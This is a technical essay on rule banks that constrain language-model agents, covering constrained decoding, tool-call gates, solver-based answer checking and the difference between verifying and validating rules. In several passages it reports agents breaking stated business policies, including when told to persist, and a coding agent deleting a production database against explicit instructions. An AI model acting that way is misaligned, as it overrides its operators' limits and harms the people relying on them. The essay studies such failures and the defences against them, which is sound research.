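# Rule banks outside a language model: whether they make its behaviour verifiable, and what verification establishes

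## What a rule bank is and where it acts on a language model

A rule bank is a store of explicit, machine-checkable rules that sits outside a language model and limits what the model may say or do. A language model is a program that continues text. Companies now build agents in which the model reads a customer's message, looks up records and issues commands that change a booking or send a refund. A rule bank holds the company's policy for this work in a form that an ordinary program can apply, so compliance does not depend on the model alone. Its appeal is that compliance might be verified by a proof that the system cannot break its rules, rather than only by tests of how often it has followed them.

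A typical rule is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", from the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests customer-service agents in simulated businesses. A few lines later, the policy includes a warning that the booking software does not check this for the agent, so the software will not stop an agent that tries to modify such a flight.

### Why an instruction in the prompt gives no guarantee

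A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

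*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a support agent has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The chance of a denial falls to 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at 2. It never reaches zero, because each probability is proportional to an exponential, which is always positive. Many systems do cut off the least likely tokens or always take the top one, but they select by rank, without checking any rule. Always taking the top token makes the output repeatable under fixed conditions, but that token may still break the policy. Testing every possible output is also infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10^94 possible continuations of just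 twenty tokens.

An instruction in the prompt enters this process as more text. It changes the scores, usually in the right direction because developers train models to follow instructions, but it does not remove any continuation. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and traces to it an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

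How often the instruction fails varies greatly with the model and the situation. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, gave the τ²-bench airline policy to an agent running on a small open model and found that 66.3% of its state-changing commands broke at least one clause they could check. The figure drops to 36.8% on a more lenient reading of when the agent needs the customer's confirmation. Stronger models did better in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to retail and airline policies 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%.

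*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer open models on office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In 4.7% of runs, the models broke rules that the user had stated. When the same rules were in an internal document, the rate was 32.2%. When the agents were also told to persist until the job was done, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with the instruction to persist, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before it first used a work tool, so ignorance of the rule explains almost none of them. One model, GLM 5.3, broke document rules in only 1.0% of runs with that instruction, against 89.7% for the worst model, so a prompt can make compliance very likely. But even the 1.0% is a frequency, measured only on these tasks.

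### Where the rules can act

A rule bank can intervene while the model is choosing tokens. In constrained decoding, a program removes at each step the tokens that would make the output break a formal rule. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which the program tests every candidate token against the rule and sets the probability of those that fail to zero, and the system samples from the rest. A grammar that lists the permitted tool names, such as the one in *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), prevents the model from naming any other tool.

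A grammar alone cannot enforce the basic-economy rule, because the fare class is in the airline's database and not in the text. A filter would have to look up the booking while the model was partway through writing the command. Agent-C, a system built by Kamath and colleagues, works roughly this way. It parses the half-written command, queries the relevant records and checks whether the command would break the specification. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate a different one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both reached 100% conformance with Agent-C.

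A checker can instead apply the rules to a finished answer. For example, a customer asks whether she can move her basic economy flight to Friday, and the model drafts "Yes, for a fee". The checker translates the question and the draft into formulas, compares them with the rule bank and reports a conflict before the customer sees anything. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes Amazon's product as working roughly this way. The model can still write false sentences, and the surrounding application may withhold the draft, send it back for rewriting or show it anyway.

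The rules can also act on a proposed action through a gate, a program that allows or blocks each command before the software carries it out. In NOMOS, the airline sentence becomes a record with a type (forbidden), a predicate, a guarded tool and the original wording. The predicate is a yes-or-no condition, here whether the cabin is basic economy, and the guarded tool is the command that updates a reservation's flights. When the agent issues that command, the gate checks the condition for that booking. If the condition is true, the gate blocks the command and returns an error that quotes the original wording, so the agent can try something else. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's assertions.

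On the airline tasks, the gate cut the share of state-changing commands that broke a checked clause from 66.3% to 2.6%. The three remaining violations all concerned a baggage charge that the stored rules did not cover. The gate checks only commands, so an agent whose call has just been blocked may still tell the customer that the flight has been changed.

In all these arrangements, the model produces an output and the rules can only block it. Dávila Quintero's *Decompiling Language Models into Logic Programs* sketches a fourth arrangement, in which the language model translates the customer's question into a logical query, a separate logic engine derives the answer from stored rules, and the model puts that answer back into ordinary language. The model no longer decides whether the Friday flight is allowed, but it can still mistranslate the question or misstate the answer. The rule bank also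 has to contain more than prohibitions, which are enough to block an output but not to derive a "yes".

### Rules, solvers and what follows from them

The reason a prohibition cannot yield a "yes" becomes clear once the rule is a formula. Take three variables, each true or false: whether the fare is basic economy, whether the request changes the flight, and whether the airline permits the request. The rule then reads:

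basic economy AND changes flight → NOT permitted

Suppose a customer wants to change a flight and nobody has looked up the fare. Two variables are unknown, whether the fare is basic economy and whether the change is permitted, so there are four possible cases. The rule excludes the case in which the fare is basic economy and the change is permitted. The change is permitted in one of the remaining three. A claim is consistent with the rules if it is true in at least one case they allow, and entailed by them if it is true in every case they allow. The claim "this change is permitted" is therefore consistent with the rules but not entailed by them.

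Adding the fact that the fare is basic economy leaves one case, in which the request is not permitted. Together, the rule and this fact entail "not permitted" and contradict "permitted". If the fare were something else, two cases would remain, one with permission and one without. The rule does not cover other fares, so a logic engine needs further rules to derive a "yes".

A person can list the cases by hand when there are three variables, but hundreds of variables require a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. An SMT solver also handles numbers, so a rule can mention a price or a count of days. To test whether a claim is consistent with the rules and facts, the solver searches for a case that satisfies all of them. To test whether the claim is entailed, it searches for a case that satisfies the rules, the facts and the *denial* of the claim.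 If none exists, the claim is true in every case that satisfies the rules and facts. *VeriCoT* (2025), a system that checks a model's reasoning step by step, uses the solver Z3 for both tests.

Rules can also contradict each other. For example, the airline might add a rule that lets every customer change flights within a day of booking. For a basic economy ticket bought an hour ago, no case would then satisfy both this rule and the existing one. Entailment then can't settle whether the change is allowed. A claim is entailed if it holds in every case that satisfies the rules, so when no such case exists, "permitted" and "not permitted" are both entailed. A checker should therefore test for contradictions before it reports any other result.

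When the fare is unknown, a system that blocks only contradictions will allow the flight change, but a system that requires entailment will hold it back. The gate of Yu and colleagues does both, depending on the type of rule. If a fact is missing, a prohibition such as the basic-economy rule lets the call pass, but a precondition such as the customer's confirmation blocks it until the fact is known.

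### Obeying the rule and having the right rule

Verification means checking whether a system obeys its rule, while validation means checking whether the rule is the right one. (AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses "validate" for checking an answer against the stored rules, which is verification in this sense.) A system can pass verification perfectly even if its rule is wrong, as in the documented case of the basic-economy rule.

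A second clause in the τ²-bench policy lets every passenger, including those in basic economy, change cabin as long as the flights stay the same. The booking software handles cabin changes and flight changes through the same command. The NOMOS rule blocks that command for every basic economy booking, so it also stops passengers who only want to change cabin. The rule had passed all the system's structural checks, which establish that the predicate and the tool exist and fit together. When Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had succeeded, all 15 of this rule's refusals in their sample blocked requests to change only the cabin. At least four of those requests were legitimate. Another language model, acting as judge, objected to the remaining 11 on grounds unrelated to the rule, such as the payment method.

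Comparing the compiled airline rules with a second, hand-written set had not exposed the fault. The hand-written set agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled rules made on the recorded runs, because its author had written the same rule just as broadly. Two formal versions of a policy can therefore match exactly even when both depart from it. Only reading the policy's English clauses revealed the mistake.

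Sometimes the English policy does not settle the matter either. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, considers a basic economy passenger who upgrades the cabin and then, with the better fare, asks to change the flight. The policy allows each step by itself but does not cover the sequence. Among agents built on GPT-5, Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3, some attempted the two-step route and others refused it. The benchmark's maintainers later revised two tasks that depend on this question, so that the correct answer allows the route in one and refuses it in the other. A solver cannot settle the question, because the airline never decided it. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and also found that the bottleneck was the specification, the formal statement against which everything else is checked.

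### Expert systems and the present hope

Explicit rules are much older than language models. In the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programmers stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and wrote a separate inference engine to apply them. MYCIN, built at Stanford, used several hundred such rules to recommend antibiotics. These systems could show which rules had led to a conclusion, but filling them took a lot of work because people had to extract and write every rule by hand. They also could not handle free-form questions.

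Language models handle free-form questions well but offer no such record, which made it attractive to combine them with rule-based systems. In 2023, two systems, Logic-LM and LINC, used a language model to translate a problem into logic and a solver or theorem prover to do the deduction. In *Symbolic Working Memory Enhances Language Models for Complex Rule Application* (2024), Wang, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 applied a single rule reliably but lost accuracy over several steps, especially when the rules came out of order. They therefore stored the rules in an external memory, in both English and the logic language Prolog, and had a program pick the applicable rule at each step. The model still drew the conclusion, so that step remained probabilistic. More recent work, such as *FOL-Proof* (2026), focuses on verifying the translation from text into logic. Language models now often write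 the rules as well, which removes the expense of having people write them but introduces new errors.

The essay *Position* (2026) states the strongest form of the hope for verifiable behaviour. If a sound verifier certifies every result before the system accepts it, nobody needs to trust the neural network that proposed it. The standard example is mathematics, where a language model proposes proof steps in the formal language Lean, and Lean's kernel, a small and well-studied program, accepts only valid ones. The model's mistakes waste time but never produce a false theorem. If another neural network checks the results instead, the guarantee is only probabilistic.

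For the airline, the argument is that no forbidden change will reach the booking system, even if the model is confused, manipulated or replaced by a new version. An auditor can read the ten rules in the NOMOS airline gate, but not the billions of numbers inside the model. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a theorem in Lean is formal from the start, while the airline's policy is a page of English. A certificate covers only the formula that a person or a model has written to represent that policy.

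## Blocking tokens that would break a rule

Constrained decoding applies a rule as early as possible, while the model is choosing its next token. It has the simplest proof of all the arrangements, but the proof is about strings of characters, so a developer must first turn the rule into an exact description of the permitted strings.

### From a rule to a list of permitted tokens

A rule can be expressed as a formal language, which is the set of strings that obey it. If the rule is simple, a finite automaton can describe this set. The automaton reads a text from left to right and moves between a fixed number of states. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the phrase "gets cold" must appear. The automaton starts in state A and moves to B when it reads "gets". If the next word is "cold", it moves to C and stays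 there. Another "gets" keeps it in B, and any other word returns it to A. It accepts a text if it is in C at the end. *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2024) lists other rules that automata can express, such as a ban on certain words, an exact number of sentences or a closed vocabulary. Developers can also combine several automata into one that accepts only texts that obey all the rules.

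A finite automaton cannot match brackets nested to any depth, because it has only a fixed number of states to count with. Program code and data formats such as JSON allow such nesting, so developers describe them with a context-free grammar, a list of rewriting rules that generates every valid text and no others. A parser uses the grammar to track what may come next as it reads the text.

At each step, the parser finds the admissible tokens, those that can still be continued into a string in the language. The decoder masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one. It then draws a token, and the parser moves on. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy support agent, a denial had a probability of 1.9%. If a rule excludes denials, the probabilities of the other three options rise from 63.7%, 20.2% and 14.2% to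 64.9%, 20.6% and 14.5%.

The model's tokens rarely match the words of the grammar, so the parser has to track half-written words as well as finished ones. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a grammar for bit-vector formulas with the operators "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". When the model has written only "bv", all three are still possible, so the parser must allow "a", "l" or "o" next and block "x".

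### What the proof covers

Blocking these tokens guarantees that every completed output belongs to the formal language. A model finishes by producing an end marker, and the decoder allows that marker only when the text so far is already a string in the language. The guarantee does not depend on the model's weights, the prompt or the temperature, so it holds equally for a strong model, a weak one and one that somebody has manipulated.

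Blocking tokens does not ensure a valid output if the software stops the model at a length limit, because the result is then only the beginning of a valid string, such as a JSON record without its closing brace. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) allowed models 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds to write each short program in the language TypeScript. Under a constraint, the small model Gemma 2 2B hit one of these limits in 6.4% of its runs on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, compared with 0.1% without the constraint. One remedy is to make the limit part of the rule, so that a token is allowed only if a valid ending still fits. The method in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) guarantees a valid output within any given token budget in this way.

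The guarantee also requires that the model never reaches a dead end, where no token is admissible. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume this in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. A correct parser avoids dead ends by definition, because it admits a token only if the text can still be completed without breaking a rule. A filter that checks only whether the text has already broken a rule can reach a dead end.

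An example from Hè and Apostolaki (2025), in *Just-in-Time Logic Enforcement*, shows the difference. A model has to fill in five missing measurements of network traffic. None may exceed 60, they must add up to 100, and at least one must reach 30 because the network was congested. The model has written 20, 15 and 25. A fourth value of 20 would not break a rule yet, but the fifth would then also have to be 20, and no value would reach 30. Their system, LeJIT, avoids this by running an SMT solver during decoding. The solver finds that the fourth value must lie between 0 and 10 or between 30 and 40, and LeJIT masks the digits that lead to any other value. The model then picks 39, so the last value must be 1.

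Hè and Apostolaki used LeJIT to enforce 716 such rules on a small GPT-2 model, which cut the violation rate from 18% to zero. With the solver running, generating about 30,000 outputs took five hours instead of a little over one. Another program had extracted the 716 rules from the training data, so a zero violation rate means only that no output broke an extracted rule, and those rules may not all be true of the network. When LeJIT enforced only four rules written by people, the violation rate was still about 7%.

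The software that computes the allowed tokens must also be correct. In the TypeScript experiments, 0.69% of the constrained programs were invalid for reasons other than a time or length limit.

### Valid strings with the wrong probabilities

Masking also changes how likely the permitted outputs are relative to each other. Write p for the model's own probabilities, L for the formal language and A_t for the set of admissible tokens at step t. The masked decoder draws each token from

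q(y_t | y_<t) = p(y_t | y_<t) · 1[y_t ∈ A_t] / Σ_{v ∈ A_t} p(v | y_<t)

where y_<t is the text so far and 1[…] equals one if the condition in the brackets holds and zero otherwise. One might expect this to give the same result as letting the model write freely and keeping only the valid outputs. That would be the true conditional distribution over whole strings:

p(y | L) = p(y) · 1[y ∈ L] / Σ_{y′ ∈ L} p(y′)

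The two formulas differ because the first rescales at every step and the second only once, at the end. Özgü and colleagues show the effect with strings of five bits. A string that starts with 0 must be 00000, while a string that starts with 1 can continue in any way, so there are 17 valid strings. If the model gives all 32 possible strings the same probability, each valid string has probability 1/17 under the true conditional distribution.

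Under masking, the first bit can be 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. After a 0, only 0 is allowed at each of the four remaining steps, so rescaling raises its probability from 1/2 to 1 at each step. The string 00000 is therefore generated half the time, 8.5 times as often as it should be, and each of the other 16 allowed strings has probability 1/32.

The mask checks whether a valid ending exists after a token, but not how likely the model is to reach one. Nie and colleagues call this likelihood the token's future validity, Φ. The correct probability of a token is proportional to p · Φ. In the example, Φ is 1/16 for a first bit of 0 and 1 for a first bit of 1, so the products are 1/32 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17. Masking amounts to setting Φ to 1 for every admissible token, and Nie and colleagues prove that it is exact only if Φ is the same for all of them. They also prove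 that computing Φ exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general, which places it among counting problems with no known efficient method.

The gap could be computed for small languages. It was measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. For Qwen3-8B with JSON formats that allowed only 3 to 24 different strings, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68. It reached 0.996 for sequences of balanced brackets, an extreme case because the unconstrained model completed a valid sequence only about once in ten million attempts.

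Blocking tokens guarantees that the output follows the rules, but it can make that output a bad one. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model whose most likely next words, "great" and "huge", are outside the grammar. The decoder picks "real" from the improbable words that remain, and the output becomes "real disaster", although "major success" was both valid and correct. Tests of a model without the constraint are therefore a poor guide to how good its answers will be with it.

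### Corrections and their cost

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the software discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. This gives the true conditional distribution but can take a long time. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B was asked for test scripts for a database program, and only 2 of 500 samples fitted the grammar.

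A 2024 method called ASAp records each failed attempt and lowers the probability of repeating it. Its output approaches the correct distribution in the limit. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp slows down badly when many different errors are possible, because it has to discover each one separately. On the database scripts, 100 ASAp samples were further from the correct distribution than the output of plain masking. With a full grammar for database queries, Özgü and colleagues waited about 84 minutes for a single sample.

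Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start from a masked output w and revise it repeatedly. At each round, the software cuts w at a random position and lets the masked decoder write a new ending, which gives a candidate w′. It accepts the candidate with probability

min{1, [p(w′) · r(w | w′)] / [p(w) · r(w′ | w)]}

where r(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ from w. The formula needs only the model's probabilities for two complete strings, because the sum over all valid strings, which nobody can compute, cancels out. Every intermediate version is valid, and the distribution moves steadily towards the correct one. The price is that the model has to write many endings for each output. In a small cost comparison by Özgü and colleagues, this method took between 2.4 and 20 times as long per valid sample as their own.

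Zhang and colleagues avoid the repeated sampling by estimating Φ with a second, simpler model. Their system, Ctrl-G, uses a hidden Markov model, which at each step is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, produces a token with probabilities that depend only on that state, and then moves to another state. Since its future depends only on its current state, a program can calculate exactly how likely it is to satisfy an automaton. The program works backwards from the last position and stores one number for each pair of hidden state and automaton state. Ctrl-G then draws each token from

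p(y_t | y_<t, rule) ∝ p_LM(y_t | y_<t) · p_HMM(rule | y_t, y_<t)

where the first factor comes from the language model and the second from the hidden Markov model. For the 7-billion-parameter model TULU2, Zhang and colleagues generated 5 million samples and trained a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states, or about 2 billion parameters, to imitate them. They did this once, and the same model then serves any rule in automaton form. Producing n tokens takes time proportional to n · m · h², where m is the number of transitions in the automaton and h the number of hidden states.

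The approximation affects the quality of the text but not compliance, because a token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy gets a second factor of exactly zero. When a sentence had to end with "in the park", plain masking produced disjointed words followed by the phrase, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". In a test on continuing stories with required phrases and lengths, Ctrl-G met the constraints every time. GPT-4, a much larger model that is now several generations old, met them 57% of the time. Human raters who did not know the constraints scored GPT-4's continuations slightly higher on average, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 4.08 for Ctrl-G's.

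Ctrl-G needs a finite automaton, so it cannot directly handle the grammar of a programming or query language. SHIM, a system by Özgü and colleagues, can handle such grammars and needs less computation. It estimates Φ from information the parser already has: its current state, the half-written word and the candidate token. They trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs, each labelled valid or invalid. On 12 of 14 bit-vector grammars, SHIM came closer to the true distribution than masking did. It took 2.5 seconds per output on average, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. There is less evidence for database queries, where SHIM was tested on only four examples and improved the result on three. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so the mask's original guarantee still holds.

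Tuccio and colleagues train the language model itself to give more probability to outputs that are both valid and faithful to the input. This improved the results of constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points over three tasks, with no extra computation per answer. But they trained a separate version for each task and its grammar, so their method loses one advantage of an external rule bank, which is that a company can change a rule without retraining anything.

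### When the rule is narrower than what people want

All these corrections take the grammar as given, but a grammar may exclude outputs that it should allow. Biagiola and colleagues call the program that enforces a constraint unsound if it lets invalid outputs through and incomplete if it blocks valid ones. Incompleteness is easier to miss because, unlike unsoundness, it doesn't break the guarantee.

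The TypeScript constraint that Biagiola and colleagues used, which earlier researchers had built, covers types as well as syntax. It is incomplete. For example, it does not support calls to functions defined later in the program, although TypeScript allows them. Biagiola and colleagues ran six models on the 159 HumanEval problems, ten times each at three temperatures, and two of the models on a second set of 390 problems. The models solved more problems without the constraint in all but two comparisons, and in those two the difference was not significant. At the lowest temperature, for instance, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

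In one failure, Gemma 2 2B was writing a program to count palindromes and was about to call a function, "isPalindrome", that it would have defined further down. The constraint blocked the name after "is". The model completed it as "isNaN", an existing function that tests for something unrelated, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same block made the model loop until it reached the limit. The constraint would have rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that this model had written without it and that compiled correctly. Training Qwen 2.5 32B to write programs that the constraint accepts raised its constrained score to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the constraint.

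A second experiment varied how complete the rule was. TOML is a simple format for configuration files, and its grammar is small enough for a constraint to cover completely. With the complete grammar, the share of files that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen 2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5% for the more capable Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B, which made almost no syntax errors even without the constraint. Biagiola and colleagues then forbade the optional space before the equals sign, which does not limit what a file can express. The 80B model's share of exact matches fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, and about 97% of its runs ended at a time or length limit. Forbidding comments had no effect on that model.

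So the damage depends on how often the model would have used the forbidden form, and someone reading the rule might well not foresee the damage. The basic-economy rule in NOMOS was also too strict and blocked legitimate cabin changes, but the gate returned an error message that the agent could read and react to. A mask returns no message, and the model has to continue from text it would hardly ever have written itself.

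### Rules beyond syntax

Even a complete grammar cannot prevent some errors. TOML forbids defining the same key twice in one place, but its grammar cannot express this rule. Without a constraint, Qwen 2.5 32B produced 102 invalid files out of 1,000, and 66 of them broke it. With the complete grammar, 6.6% of its files were still invalid.

*Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (Chen, Babikian and Hernández López, 2026) extends decoding to rules of this kind. Its system, MeMoDecode, works on small, special-purpose formal languages. In one of them, CLEVR, a program is a chain of steps that answers a question about a picture. To answer "What color is the cube?", the program takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the cubes, checks that there is exactly one, and reports its color. A grammar can ensure that each step and each link is well formed. Another 17 rules apply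 to the structure as a whole. For example, the chain must have no loops, and each step must receive the right type of input.

MeMoDecode applies the grammar mask as usual. Whenever the model completes a unit, such as a step or a link, a program translates it into facts and adds them to a partial description of the result, in which everything not yet written counts as unknown. A solver called Refinery then checks whether any way of filling in the unknowns would satisfy all the rules. If so, MeMoDecode keeps the unit. Otherwise it deletes the unit, and the model tries again from the last good point. After 50 failed attempts, MeMoDecode stops checking the structural rules and enforces only the grammar.

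Because of this fallback, MeMoDecode does not guarantee that an output obeys the structural rules. Chen and colleagues instead prove that it never scores lower than grammar masking with the same model, prompt and random seed, assuming that the solver rejects a unit only when no valid completion exists and that inconsistent outputs score zero. If grammar masking would have produced a consistent output, the solver rejects nothing and the two outputs are identical. Otherwise, grammar masking scores zero, which is the lowest possible score.

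Chen and colleagues tested six open models on four such languages. On CLEVR, 64.8% of Llama 3.3 70B's programs obeyed all the rules without constraints, 58.2% did with the grammar, and 77.0% did with MeMoDecode. The share of correct answers was 52.0% with the grammar and 65.7% with MeMoDecode. For the small Qwen3 0.6B, the share of programs that obeyed all the rules rose from 5.6% to 31.2%, but each program took about seven times as long, mostly because of retries. MeMoDecode scored lower than grammar masking in one of 20,250 paired comparisons. In that case, the model wrote a very large identification number, which caused an arithmetic overflow that made the solver reject a valid unit. The theorem assumes a solver without such bugs.

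LeJIT reached zero violations because its solver computes the permitted values before the model writes them. This is practical for numbers with a range but harder for open-ended structures, where MeMoDecode can only test what the model has proposed. Almost a quarter of Llama's CLEVR programs still broke a rule, even though a solver checked them as the model wrote them.

### The "eligible" field

In all these systems, the rules relate parts of the output to each other or to data the software already holds. Suppose an airline requires its agent to end every request with a JSON record whose "eligible" field is true or false. A customer asks to move a basic economy flight, so the correct value is false. The mask allows either value because both fit the format.

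Suppose the right value is "false", but the model gives "true" a probability of 60%, "false" 20%, and tokens outside the format, such as "yes", the remaining 20%. Masking raises "true" to 75% and "false" to 25%, so the wrong value is still three times as likely as the right one. Correcting the distribution for how often each value leads to a valid record does not help either if the model is equally likely to complete the record validly after both values. In that case, masking already gives the model's exact distribution over valid records.

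A stricter rule could require the record to state the cabin first and then force "eligible" to be false whenever the cabin is basic economy and the request is a flight change. An automaton can enforce this, and no record would contradict itself. But the model could still write "economy" for a basic economy ticket, which would allow "true" again. The software could instead look up the fare and build a grammar for that request that allows only "false". That would work, but the software would have decided the case before the model wrote anything. If the model is to decide, catching a wrong value requires checking what the answer means. A rule about earlier steps, such as whether the customer has confirmed, also requires a record of the agent's actions.

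## Checking a finished answer against stored rules

A program can check what an answer means once the model has finished writing it. Amazon sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how the service works and how it performed in tests. A solver compares each answer from a company's chatbot with the stored rules and can prove its result. But language models write the rules and translate the answers, so only tests can show how reliable the service is as a whole.

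### From policy text to stored rules

ARc first splits the policy document into passages. A language model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes them as variables and rules in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. If the output contains an error, such as broken syntax, ARc sends it back to the model for repair. Each variable gets a type and a description in English. AWS gives the example of a parental-leave policy with three variables: whether the employee works full-time, how many months they have worked, and whether they are eligible. One rule connects them:

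full-time AND months employed > 12 → eligible for parental leave

Because ARc handles the passages separately, one concept can end up with two names. ARc therefore compares the variables' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It merges variables whose embeddings are close and renames those that have the same name but different meanings. Then it joins all the rules into one bank. From a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Human review of the rules before the company uses them is optional.

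The rules can contain numbers, true-or-false variables and variables with a fixed list of values. They cannot contain quantifiers, the logical symbols for "every" and "there is". An and colleagues left quantifiers out because policies that people have to read rarely need complicated ones.

### Translating the answer

Each time the chatbot drafts an answer, language models translate the question and the draft into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (what the answer asserts). Suppose an employee writes that they have worked full-time for 18 months and asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. The premises are then "full-time = true" and "months employed = 18", and the conclusion is "eligible = true".

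The models may use only variables already in the bank, and they rely on the variables' English descriptions to find the right ones. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of "months employed" does not mention that users may give the time in years, a model may fail to convert "2 years" to 24.

To catch mistakes, ARc has three models translate the same text independently. Two translations can look different and still mean the same, so a solver compares what they entail. For premises P and a conclusion C, the confidence score is

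confidence = (number of translations T such that T ⊨ (P → C) and T ⊭ ¬P) / k

where k is the number of models and ⊨ means "entails". A translation supports the pair if it entails "if P, then C". It must also leave P possible, because a translation that rules out P would entail "if P, then anything". If all three translations agree, the score is 1. If one of them has the opposite conclusion, the majority version scores 2/3 and the other 1/3. By default, ARc requires a score of 1 and otherwise reports that the translation is ambiguous. Even a perfect score shows only that the models read the text in the same way, and they may all have misread it.

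### The seven verdicts

The solver then compares each translated claim with the rule bank, M. An answer can contain several claims, each with its own verdict.

| Verdict | Condition | Example under the parental-leave rule |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P entail C | Full-time for 18 months: "You are eligible" |
| Invalid | M and P entail NOT C | Full-time for 18 months: "You are not eligible" |
| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither C nor NOT C | Full-time, length of service unknown: "You are eligible" |
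| Impossible | M entails NOT P | An employee who is both full-time and not full-time |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few models agree on the translation | "Can they take leave?", where "they" could be anyone |
| NoTranslations | The models cannot express the text in the bank's variables | A question about the weather |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation exceeds the size limit | A very long answer with hundreds of claims |

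ARc tests for Impossible before the other three logical verdicts. This test exposed two clashing rules in an airline's refund policy.

An answer can be Satisfiable even if most readers of the policy would call it wrong. Suppose the chatbot tells a full-time employee with three months of service that they are eligible. The rule states who is eligible but does not exclude anyone else, so the solver finds one case in which this employee is eligible and another in which they are not, and returns Satisfiable. For the verdict to be Invalid, the bank needs a second rule, that *only* full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible.

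ARc returns evidence with each logical verdict. For Valid, Invalid and Impossible, it lists the relevant rules so an independent theorem prover can confirm the result. For Satisfiable, it gives one case where the answer is true and one where it is false.

### A park visit for $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the verdict Satisfiable with a park's admission policy. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half of the resulting fee with credits, each worth $1. The park sells credits for $0.60 each, in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense".

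A senior with a budget of $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it is not enough. The premises are that the visitor is a senior, that it is low season and that the budget is $35.40. The conclusion is that the visitor cannot enter. The cost depends on whether the visitor buys credits:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
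| After the discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends | $32.50 in cash | $9 for credits and $23.125 in cash, together $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits. Using 15 credits brings the visit six cents under budget. Ten would save too little, and 20 would exceed half the fee.

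Neither the rules nor the premises determine how many credits the visitor buys, so the rules allow both cases in the table. The answer "not enough" is true in one and false in the other, so it is consistent with the rules but not entailed by them, and the verdict is Satisfiable. An and colleagues also had two 2025 language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judge the chatbot's answer. Both labelled it valid. They calculated the $35.75 correctly but ruled out the credits because of the lower discount, without calculating the cost of a visit with credits.

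Even Satisfiable is too lenient a verdict on the answer "no". The visitor wants to know whether there is a way to get in, and there is one, so the answer is wrong. ARc treats the number of credits as an unknown fact, although the visitor can choose it. The natural way to express that choice, "there is a number of credits for which the budget is enough", needs a quantifier.

The verdict also depends on how the tax rule is read, and the solver cannot determine which reading the park intended. The calculation above applies the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125, a visit with 15 credits would cost about $35.94, so no option would fit the budget and the same answer, "not enough", would be Valid.

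### A test on British government policies

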